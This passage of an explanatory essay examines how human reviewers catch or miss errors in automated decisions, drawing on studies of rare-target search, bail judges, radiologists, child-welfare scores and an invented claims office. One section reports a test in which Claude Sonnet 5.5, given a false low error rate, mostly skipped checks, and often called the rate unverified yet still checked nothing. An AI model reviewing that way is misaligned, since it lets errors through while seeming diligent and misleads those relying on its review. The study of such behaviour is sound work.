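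The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave that answer. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus, which may have made the road look open. Waymo judges its agents on handling time as well as correctness, so they may also feel some pressure to answer fast, though it withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake.

Better wording could make such a slip less dangerous. If the car asked "Have the red lights stopped and the stop arms folded in?", a careless "No" would keep it stopped, and it would proceed only if the agent confirmed that both had happened. The agent should also be able to answer "can't tell". When an answer contradicts what the car has already acted on, as it did here, a second agent could confirm it. Each of these changes would keep some cars waiting longer at buses that are about to leave. The delay is minor on most days but adds to the queue when many cars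 need help at once.

Remote agents are probably only part of the problem with school buses. Waymo changed its software in November 2025 to make cars stay stopped, but most of the known violations came after that. In November 2026 the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). It has not been established how many of those cars had asked an agent first.

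### What the reviewer should not see

The details that make a case file more useful also show a stranger more about the customer. Meta faced this problem in September 2026 with Muse, an AI agent that can phone businesses to book a haircut or ask about a bill. Some businesses hung up when they heard an AI, so Meta let Muse pass calls to people in call centres and began testing this with half of its employees, according to The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*.

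A Meta vice-president said that some tests that handed calls to people reached a success rate of 95–98%, higher than the AI managed alone. But according to internal posts described in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026), at least one tester had shared information on the assumption that only software would handle it, and found out only afterwards that a person had made the call. When Meta assured staff that the callers had been trained to protect data, one employee replied that training is not a security mechanism. Another reported that a caller had made a racist remark while negotiating the employee's bill.

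The vice-president admitted that starting without proper disclosure "was a miss", and Meta withdrew the feature. Bell (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* that Meta later opened Muse's phone calls to paying subscribers. A company spokesman had said that human callers would come only with safeguards and disclosure.

Google put people behind an agent before Meta did. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* reports that, according to Google in 2019, about a quarter of the calls by its booking system, Duplex, began with a human voice, and people had to step in on 15% of the rest. Exception routing makes this kind of exposure normal, because people read the cases that software can't finish. These cases are often more personal than the ones nobody needs to read. The case about the child's medicine, for example, is more personal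 than an ordinary storm claim.

Before customers write anything, the claims office should tell them that a person may read it. The office can then show the reviewer only the information needed to answer the question. To decide the firefighters' claim, she needs to know what the medicine cost, when it was bought and that it has to stay frozen, but not the child's name or diagnosis. Zoox similarly gives its remote agents no access to riders' personal information.

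This conflicts with the advice to show the original documents, and software that blacks out personal details could hide the deciding fact, just as a summary can omit it. A workable compromise is to mask those details by default, mark where something is hidden, and let the reviewer uncover it if she gives a reason, with the office logging each time she does. Aurora, the driverless truck company, already records its remote assistants' sessions from the moment they open the tool and ties each session to a named user.

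## How well reviewers find rare errors and what helps

Even with a good case file, a reviewer may approve a wrong decision because she has come to expect correct ones. When few cases contain what people are looking for, they conclude more readily that there is nothing to find, and they miss a larger share of the targets that do appear. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target.

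In the invented claims office, prevalence depends on which claims people see. If they reviewed every claim, 2% of the decisions they saw would be wrong. In the flagged queue, prevalence equals the precision of the flags, about 13%, and among unflagged claims it is 0.45%. Flagging should therefore help reviewers notice errors, but in one experiment with 10% prevalence, people still missed half of the targets.

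### Why people miss what they rarely see

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people did an artificial baggage-screening task, looking for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, writes that earlier research suggests people change how they search when targets are rare. They want stronger evidence before they report a target, which reduces both false alarms and correct detections, and they stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes eye-movement studies that fit this account, in which searchers look at fewer objects in each picture when targets are rare. A claims reviewer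 might similarly dismiss an odd receipt as harmless or stop opening the attachments.

Some misses are more like slips of the hand. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can fall into a habit of answering "absent" too quickly. They sometimes catch these slips if they can correct their last answer, so an undo button is a simple precaution.

Wanting stronger evidence is partly sensible. Suppose that a mismatched date appears in 60% of the office's wrong decisions and 5% of its right ones. If π is the prevalence of wrong decisions, the chance that a claim with a mismatched date is wrong is

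$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{mismatch}) = \frac{0.6\pi}{0.6\pi + 0.05(1-\pi)}$$

This comes to 92% when half the decisions are wrong, 65% in the flagged queue, 20% if people review every claim, and 5% among unflagged claims. The same clue is weaker evidence when errors are rare.

But how sure a reviewer needs to be before changing a decision also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If a missed error costs $2,000 and wrongly changing a right decision costs $200, she should change any decision with more than a 9% chance of being wrong. A reviewer who changes only decisions that are probably wrong will let through a claim with a 20% chance of error, even though that is well above the threshold.

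Prevalence also varies between kinds of error. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players screen airport baggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those appearing less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players may also have been less sure what the rarest items looked like. A claims reviewer is at the same disadvantage with a spoiled-medicine claim that comes up once a year, even if 13% of the decisions in her queue are wrong.

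### Screeners and radiologists at work

Training doesn't remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested American airport security officers. The officers looked for guns, knives and bombs in X-rays of five sets of bags, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. The officers detected threats better in that set, and still did better in the fifth, when threats were rare again. Practice may explain part of this, since the fourth set came late in the test.

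Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested 14 radiologists at an American hospital by slipping 100 mammograms with fictitious names into their normal screening workload over nine months. Half showed cancer. The researchers added them so slowly that cancer prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

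| Same 100 mammograms | Normal work, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal mammograms reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers during normal work. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs were visible. The difference in false alarms was small enough to be due to chance.

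The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated when they believed the patients were real. But they may have reported abnormalities more freely in the laboratory, because a false alarm there harms nobody, while calling back a real woman causes her worry and further tests. Some of the planted cancers also came from older mammograms that the original reader had judged normal. The 30% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of cancers radiologists usually miss, though their results on the same images still differed greatly between the two settings.

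Sorting cases by risk creates streams with different prevalence. In MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, the prevalence effect was probably strongest for radiologists who read lower-risk examinations on their own, although the trial found no sign of harm overall.

### When more reviewers do not help

Several people judging the same case can still miss a rare one, as Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) show in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. They reanalysed experiments in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students knew the proportion of cancerous cells before each set and got no feedback after practice. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them.

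The researchers then drew seven students' answers at random for each image and took the majority. When the mix of cancerous and noncancerous cells was less extreme, the majority made fewer errors than the average individual. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the majority missed even more of them than individuals did, and adding voters made the result worse.

The reason is simple arithmetic. If each person has a chance *p* of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that a majority of three is right is

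$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

Voting improves accuracy only if *p*, the chance that each person is right, is above one half. It raises accuracy from 75% to 84%, but lowers it from 48.9% to 48.4%.

The office's reviewers catch 75% of wrong decisions, so a vote should help, but only if their misses are independent. Reviewers share a queue, a case file and a set of expectations, so they are likely to miss the same claims. Suppose that one reviewer would miss 40 of the 160 wrong decisions, and that everyone would miss 32 of those because the file leaves out the deciding fact. A vote of three would still miss about 33 errors a day, compared with 25 if the misses were independent. The office would also have to pay for 2,400 more reviews. A vote works better against mistakes that only one reviewer makes. If reviewers change right decisions to wrong ones independently of each other, a vote would reduce these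 mistakes from about 21 a day to one.

The office could instead send a claim to a senior reviewer whenever any one reviewer objects. If three reviewers worked independently and each missed 51% of errors, together they would miss 13%, but a 2% false-alarm rate for each would become about 6% for the group. Errors that reviewers all tend to miss would still get through. A second reviewer is probably more useful if she starts from different evidence, such as the customer's note instead of the software's summary.

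An earlier experiment also gives little support for simply adding people. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007. Neither having two people search together nor forcing people to answer more slowly improved the detection of rare targets.

### When nearly all the deferred cases are alike

Exception routing can also overrepresent one kind of case in the review queue. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three methods of learning to defer on chest X-rays, using training images of which 3.2% showed collapsed lungs. When the systems passed a tenth of the images to a person, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those showing collapsed lungs. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, collapsed lungs would make up about 12–16% of the deferred cases,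 four or five times their normal share.

The imbalance can be much greater. The researchers also made one class rare in the training data for two other tasks, classifying galaxies and offensive tweets, by removing examples of it. That class then made up about 90% of the deferred cases in five of the six combinations of task and method. A system is less confident about classes with few training examples, so it defers those cases more often.

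To find out how this affects people, Pesenti and colleagues asked people online to classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth, and analysed the answers of 226 participants. They told participants that an AI model had deferred the images, but not how many of each kind to expect, and gave them no feedback. One group saw equal numbers of the two kinds, while in the other groups 90% of the images were of one kind.

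People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was common. They classified 62% of smooth galaxies correctly when most images were smooth, compared with 72% in the balanced set. For non-smooth galaxies, the reported averages imply a similar fall, from about 78% to 65%.

This is the opposite of the prevalence effect, under which people should miss the rare kind. The most likely explanation is that participants expected a more even mix. After a long run of smooth galaxies, some may have begun to doubt their own judgment and answered "non-smooth" to balance their answers, as students do when the correct answer in a multiple-choice test is "B" several times in a row. In the unbalanced groups, the longer the run of identical answers, the more likely people were to be wrong when they switched. Pesenti and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory. But the fall to 62% suggests that people were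 compensating for the runs, because simply expecting an even mix should have left them about as accurate as the balanced group.

The two sets of results are compatible if errors depend on how common people expect each kind of case to be. The students who classified blood cells had been told that cancer was rare, and the radiologists knew it from experience. Participants in the galaxy study had no such information and no feedback to correct their guess.

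The galaxy study has important limits as a guide to office work. Its participants were lay people doing a short task, and an answer counted as correct if most earlier volunteers had given it. A claims reviewer, unlike those participants, has months to learn the mix of cases in her queue. But a new reviewer doesn't know the mix yet, and an experienced one may be wrong about it after a software update.

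The effect could cause many errors in the claims office, where 87% of flagged decisions are right. If reviewers became uneasy about confirming so many in a row and wrongly changed another 10% of the right ones, they would get 104 more claims wrong each day, more than twice the 40 errors they currently miss.

### Planted test cases

Adding some errors on purpose makes them less rare for reviewers. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that shows false images of weapons or bombs on the X-ray screen as real bags go through. Managers can also use the results to assess staff. Fox News (2015) reported that 501 officers at one airport, about 60% of them, failed the test in one month, a result the Transportation Security Administration called an anomaly. The US government audit office's report *Aviation Security* (GAO) urged the agency to ensure its testing data were complete and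 to use them fully to improve training.

The evidence that planted cases improve detection is mixed. Of the seven remedies tried in 2007, only inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, among the ordinary searches helped, and it also increased false alarms. The airport officers improved after a similar burst. CREST's *What Improves People’s Ability to Detect Rare Targets*, a guide from a British security research centre, says that short bursts of planted images spaced further apart work just as well, but warns that planted images may not yet look real enough to make threats seem more common. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people did not find a larger share of targets with planted cases than when two people screened each image.

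Planting enough errors to keep them common all day would take a lot of reviewers' time. The claims office would have to add about 187 wrong decisions a day to make a quarter of the flagged queue wrong. Its twelve reviewers can handle 1,440 claims a day, so the longer queue would use 96% of their time and waits would grow sharply. A short burst of practice at the start of the day would take less time. Each reviewer would spend about 40 minutes on ten practice claims, half of them wrongly decided, and see the right answer after each. No study here has tested how long the benefit would last with insurance claims.

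Planted cases can measure detection even if they don't improve it. With 100 of them, the office could estimate to within about eight percentage points the share of errors its reviewers catch. Evans and colleagues suggest turning their method into a routine audit. They blocked any official interpretation of the fictitious patients' cases, and when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on one, they told her it was planted. The office would have to stop planted claims from triggering real payments. It should also vary the errors, because a reviewer who learns to spot the planted ones may still miss other kinds, such as the medicine in the freezer.

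Rewarding reviewers more for finding rare errors may help a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a higher reward than common ones, but how common a target was still affected their searches more than the reward did. Judging reviewers mainly on speed gives them the opposite incentive.

### Balanced feedback and probability judgments

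Epping and colleagues tested two other remedies in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. Two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, the company behind the app. The 290 participants classified white blood cells. Two thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these were cancerous. For the other third, participants saw the right answer after each response. Of these images, 20% were cancerous for some participants and 50% for others.

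When 20% of the cells in both streams were cancerous, individuals missed around 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy ones. Balanced feedback reduced misses and increased false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer. But participants who got balanced feedback also saw more cancerous cells overall (30% instead of 20%), so the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of seeing more cancer.

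More even error rates aren't always an improvement. The claims office's flagged queue has 1,040 right decisions and 160 wrong ones. If false alarms and misses are equally harmful, raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point does as much harm as raising the miss rate by 6.5 points. Balanced feedback would help only if misses were much more harmful, or if a reviewer's doubt led to a second look instead of an immediate change.

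In the same experiment, some people answered yes or no, while others used a slider to estimate how likely a cell was to be cancerous. The slider records how unsure people are, which is lost in a yes-or-no vote. If nine people each think a cell is 40% likely to be cancerous, all nine vote no, but their average estimate is still high enough to justify another look. When 20% of the cells in the feedback were cancerous, groups of nine missed about 28% of cancerous cells using yes-or-no votes and fewer using averaged estimates.

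The researchers then corrected the probabilities with a standard formula. If *p* is the stated probability and *f*(*p*) the corrected one,

$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

They chose α and β by comparing answers on the feedback images with the truth. For example, take made-up values of 1.5 for α and 1.2 for β. A group estimate of 35% would rise to 57% and the image would then be classed as cancerous, while an estimate of 10% would rise to 11%.

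When cancer was rare in the feedback, correcting each person's answers separately raised individual misses to nearly 60%. Epping and colleagues say that such corrections can be unstable when each person has answered only a modest number of feedback images. After this correction, the group's averages were far too low. For example, about three quarters of the cells that the group rated between 29% and 43% likely to be cancerous were cancerous. A second correction, fitted to the group's averages, reduced the group's miss rate to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Unlike balanced feedback, this greatly reduced misses while raising false alarms only slightly.

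The 9% depends on nine judgments for every image. At $20 a review, that would cost the claims office $180 per claim, which makes sense only when a lot of money or harm is at stake. A cheaper version would ask each reviewer how likely the decision is to be wrong, then send claims above a threshold to a second person. The office could set the threshold using claims with known answers, pooled across all reviewers. The field experiment did not test this version, and its participants judged single images instead of reading files.

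Reviewers' misses can also affect the software. When the researchers trained an image-recognition network on the yes-or-no group labels, it missed 24% of cancerous cells, only slightly fewer than the labels had missed. An office that retrains its system on reviewers' decisions may teach it to overlook the same errors.

### Telling reviewers how often the software is wrong

Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that deferred cases may be unevenly mixed. This might have helped their participants, who seem to have expected a more even mix. But the students who missed half the cancerous cells knew exactly how rare those cells were, so telling people the mix can't be enough.

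Whether people should check less when they expect fewer errors depends on the cost of checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works this out for someone checking an AI system's draft. Let *q* be the share of drafts the person believes to be wrong, κ the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, *R* the minutes needed to repair it, and *c* the minutes it costs later if nobody finds it. If the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), the best checking time is

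$$V^* = \kappa \ln\left(\frac{q(c-R)}{\kappa}\right)$$

or zero if the result is negative. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600. Someone who expects 10% of drafts to be wrong should check for about 12 minutes, while someone who expects 1% should stop after 50 seconds. Below 0.85%, checking costs more than it saves.

Less checking is therefore reasonable when errors are rare, but it is dangerous if the reviewer is wrong about how rare they are. If 10% of the drafts are wrong but she believes 1% are, she checks for 50 seconds and lets an error through in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. She also looks more productive to anyone who measures only her speed. Someone would have to examine about 350 drafts and find no errors to establish with 95% confidence that errors are rare enough to skip checking.

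Lijo tested part of this model on an AI reviewer, so the results are not direct evidence about human reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs, each containing nine figures taken or calculated from company accounts. It could look up the original numbers, and its instructions set a penalty for each lookup and each missed error. When Claude knew the true error rate, it usually checked everything or nothing. At a 2% error rate, it looked up nothing in about three quarters of the reviews, while at 10% and above it checked every line.

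In another test, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but the instructions gave the rate as 3%. The model made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when given the true rate, and wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none. It corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so it missed errors only when it didn't look up such a line. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3% as unverified and then checked nothing.

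This was a small test of one model, with errors that Lijo had planted. It is most relevant to an office that has a second AI system check the first. People may respond differently, but a claims office could easily give them the wrong figure too. Its software is 98% accurate overall, so a manager who repeats that number to reviewers implies a 2% error rate, when the rate in their queue is nearly seven times as high.

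If the office gives reviewers an error rate, it should use the 13% that applies to flagged claims and remind them that ten right decisions in a row are normal and do not make the next one more likely to be wrong. At that rate, ten decisions in a row will all be right about a quarter of the time. The office should also tell reviewers what a missed error costs the customer, since a clue that is probably harmless may still be worth a phone call. The office will have to recalculate the rate whenever the software or the flags change.

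## When reviewers correct the system and when they follow it

A reviewer who sees the software's recommendation can accept wrong advice, for example by confirming the refusal of the firefighters' claim, or reject right advice and turn a correct payment into a wrong one. The first failure comes from automation bias, and the second often comes from algorithm aversion, a tendency to ignore a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) also divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which the person acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the system raised no alarm.

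The easiest thing for a manager to count is overrides, but the count mixes good corrections with bad ones. If π is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of those that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of right recommendations that they spoil, then

$$\text{override rate} = \pi d + (1-\pi) f$$

Very different values of *d* and *f* can give the same rate. The table shows three teams that each review the invented claims office's 1,200 flagged claims, 160 of which the software decided wrongly. Each team overrides 141 decisions, or about 12%.

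| Invented team | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled reviewers | 120 | 21 | 61 |
| Weak reviewers | 48 | 93 | 205 |
| Overrides chosen at random | 19 | 122 | 263 |

There would have been 160 errors without review, so two of these teams add more errors than they correct. Changes in the override rate are just as hard to interpret. If an update halved the number of wrong decisions in the queue to 80, the skilled team's override rate would fall to about 7%, and a manager might conclude that the team had stopped paying attention.

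Telling these teams apart requires knowing which recommendations were right. Researchers have checked this in real workplaces in several ways, with very different results.

### Child-welfare screeners and the faulty scores

When someone calls the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to send the report for investigation. Since August 2016, workers have also seen a score from 1 to 20 that predicts how likely the children are to be reported again or removed from home. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the software labels the investigation "mandatory", but a worker can decline it with a supervisor's approval.

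For a time, a technical fault fed some wrong values into the calculation, often zeros where a family had a record, so workers saw wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

Workers sent 66% of all reports labelled mandatory to be investigated, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The difference was larger when the fault made a family look safer than it was. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. The agency then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in the first group and 15% of those in the second, which suggests the extra investigations were worthwhile. Scores that were too high had less effect on workers' choices,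 except at the top of the scale.

Unlike the software, the workers heard the call and could open the original records, which still showed the family's correct history. They had also learned the job before the score existed, so they knew how to read those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues say it is unclear whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

These results don't show that anyone noticed the fault. A worker who decided mostly from the call and the records, and gave the score only modest weight, would produce the same pattern without suspecting anything. The share of the highest-risk reports that workers investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the tool arrived, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%, so they did give the score some weight. The study therefore better supports giving reviewers the original evidence than relying on them to notice when a score is wrong.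 Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, and workers still followed the mistaken "mandatory" label more than half the time.

### Judges who override bail recommendations

Bail judges did much worse in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large US mid-Atlantic city. By law, judges there must release most defendants while limiting how many miss a court date or are arrested again before trial. An algorithm scores both risks and recommends release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

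These overrides are hard to judge because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But cases go almost at random to whichever judge is on shift, and some judges release nearly everyone, so Angelova and colleagues could use those judges' cases to infer how risky the people detained by stricter judges are. They then estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge. They matched the shares because a strict judge would otherwise look skilful just for releasing few people.

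They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% of all the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

A judge's override rate was not significantly related to her performance, so real override rates can be as uninformative as those of the three invented teams. Years of experience did not predict performance either, and former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. But the differences between judges were fairly stable, since performance on the first half of a judge's cases had a correlation of 0.64 with performance on the second half.

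The judges saw a report on each defendant that could mention things the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness, signs of mental illness or a threat to a witness. In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker ones reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, but it fits the idea that extra information helps only people who can tell which parts of it matter.

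Judges may care about things the misconduct rate leaves out, such as how serious a new crime is. When the researchers weighted misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The estimates also depend on extrapolating from lenient judges to strict ones, but the share was still at least 87% in a more cautious estimate.

I would not expect claims reviewers to do this badly, and the difference lies in the task.

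A bail judge has to predict whether a defendant will turn up in court, which no document can show. A claims reviewer usually has to find out what has already happened, and she can phone the fire service to ask who cut off the power.

### Radiologists with AI advice and with patient history

An experiment can separate the effect of advice from the effect of extra information, which field records can't. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: the image alone, the image plus an AI model's predictions, the image plus the patient's clinical history, and the image plus both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used. The researchers compared each reading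 with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the patient's history did help, reducing their average distance from the specialists' opinion by 4%. This small gain may be slightly overstated, because the specialists had also seen the history.

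Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, or when the radiologist had been unsure. They did harm when the AI was uncertain, or when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they treated the two as independent evidence even though both came partly from the same X-ray. Counting the same evidence twice can make decisions worse, whereas underweighting good advice on its own only wastes some of its value.

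Suppose a claims reviewer thinks a receipt is as likely to be forged as genuine. She then notices an odd typeface, which raises the odds of forgery to 4 to 1, or 80%. The software also suggests forgery, with the same strength. If it relied on separate evidence, such as the shop's records, the odds should rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. If it only detected the same typeface, they should stay at 4 to 1. A reviewer who treats the two signals as independent but gives the software half weight (by taking the square root of its odds) arrives at 8 to 1, or 89%, which is still too high if both signals came from the typeface.

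A simple remedy is to show the evidence behind each recommendation in the case file. The office could also use a formula to combine the reviewer's judgment with the system's. When Agarwal and colleagues statistically combined an AI's predictions with estimates from radiologists who had not seen them, the result was more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, while the AI alone was more accurate than 78%. In the claims office, a reviewer would enter her own estimate of the probability of error and the software would combine it with the system's, although the formula would need enough past claims with known answers.

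Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. Sun and colleagues tested a three-way router, apparently on the same X-rays, and their result seems to conflict with that conclusion. But they trained the router on pooled readings, so its gain may not hold for individual reviewers.

### Planted errors in drafted messages

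Reviewers find advice harder to resist when it comes as finished work. In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors: a misspelled medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency treated as a stomach bug.

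At least 65% of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Only five caught the diabetic emergency, and one caught all four errors. Fox and colleagues put the detection rate at about a quarter to a third.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to how well they had checked. The rarity of errors may explain some of the misses, but 22% of the drafts contained an error, a higher rate than in the claims office's flagged queue.

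The study was small, and a careless reply could not have harmed a patient. All the physicians worked from drafts, so the results can't show how many would have missed the diabetic emergency when writing their own reply. Doctors seem to behave differently in daily use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. But a clinician can change a message's tone without correcting its medical error, so frequent editing is no better evidence of careful review than a high override rate.

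### When a person and a system beat the better of the two

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) used results from 106 experiments to compare people working with AI against the better of the two working alone. On average, the combinations did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They fell short most clearly when making decisions and did better when creating content.

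When people were better than the AI, combining the two tended to outperform either alone, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. Most of Agarwal's radiologists were less accurate than the AI and didn't gain from it, which fits this pattern.

This is mildly encouraging for exception routing, because the software sends people the cases where its confidence is low, and those are the cases where people are most likely to do better than the software. But they aren't guaranteed to. The claims office's software is right about 87% of the claims it flags, and a reviewer working alone might not reach that. The office has to measure the accuracy of both the software and the reviewers on the flagged claims, because the software's accuracy across all claims is a poor guide to which is better on the difficult ones.

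The meta-analysis compares experiments that differed in many ways, so it can't establish that the balance of skill caused the gains and losses. Most experiments also gave people advice on every case, whereas workflow designers can choose which cases to send to people and what to show them.

### What helps reviewers correct the system

Having information that the system lacks is the best-supported condition for good review. Such information improved the radiologists' readings, and access to correct records probably explains most of what the Allegheny screeners achieved. But the bail judges show that extra information is not always enough, so an office should teach reviewers which facts have changed the right answer in past claims, instead of only giving them more to read.

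Reviewers also need time to use that information. De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research that found time pressure and complex tasks may increase overreliance on automated advice, and they think having time to inspect the records helped the Allegheny screeners. The claims office could test this by giving a random half of its reviewers six minutes per claim instead of four and planting the same known errors in both queues. If the extra two minutes raised detection from 75% to 85%, reviewers would catch 16 more errors a day. The office would need about six more reviewers to keep their workload the same, so this would pay only if those errors were costly.

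A second reader helps most if she has not seen the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, because otherwise she may agree with them without judging the case herself.

The stable differences between judges suggest another remedy. An office could test each reviewer on claims with known answers and let only those who do better than the software override it on their own. The others could still object, but the claim would then go to a colleague. Measuring reviewers this way requires many test claims per person, because someone who catches seven errors out of ten may just have been lucky. Reviewers might also object less often if they see the referral as a punishment.

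### Authority and blame

A reviewer may believe that the software is wrong and still follow it because disagreeing is risky for her. If *A* is the penalty she expects for accepting wrong advice, *O* the penalty for wrongly overriding right advice, and *p* the chance that the software is wrong, she protects herself by overriding only when

$$p > \frac{O}{A+O}$$

If the penalties for wrongly overriding the software and wrongly following it are equal, the reviewer overrides when she thinks the software is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for a wrong override is four times as large, because she can't say she followed the system, she needs to be 80% sure the software is wrong. But with the costs used earlier, $2,000 for a missed error and $200 for overriding a correct decision, the office would want her to override once the chance of an error reaches about 9%.

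Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. According to McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), the recommendations changed decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same, so the judges were not just responding to new information about the defendant. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes.

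More public scrutiny doesn't necessarily correct this. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct rates hardly changed. A judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice may face a scandal if that person commits a crime, while few voters will hear about a needless detention.

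In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva argues that reviewers need the authority to say something is wrong without being penalized for it. This is a practitioner's opinion, but it follows from the incentives above. An override should take no more clicks, explanation or approval than an acceptance, unless the office has a specific reason to make overriding harder. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject a "mandatory" label but not to accept it. They still rejected a third of those labels, though the extra step may have deterred some workers.

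The person who follows the system can also end up with the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how people hold the nearest human operator responsible for a failure over which she had little control. The title refers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator takes the blame and the technological system is protected. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had shaped them.

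A claims reviewer could easily be in this position. Suppose she spends four minutes with a summary that never mentions firefighters, then confirms the refusal of the firefighters' claim. The record will show that she approved the refusal. If the family complains, the office can discipline her without changing the summary, and the next reviewer will make the same mistake.

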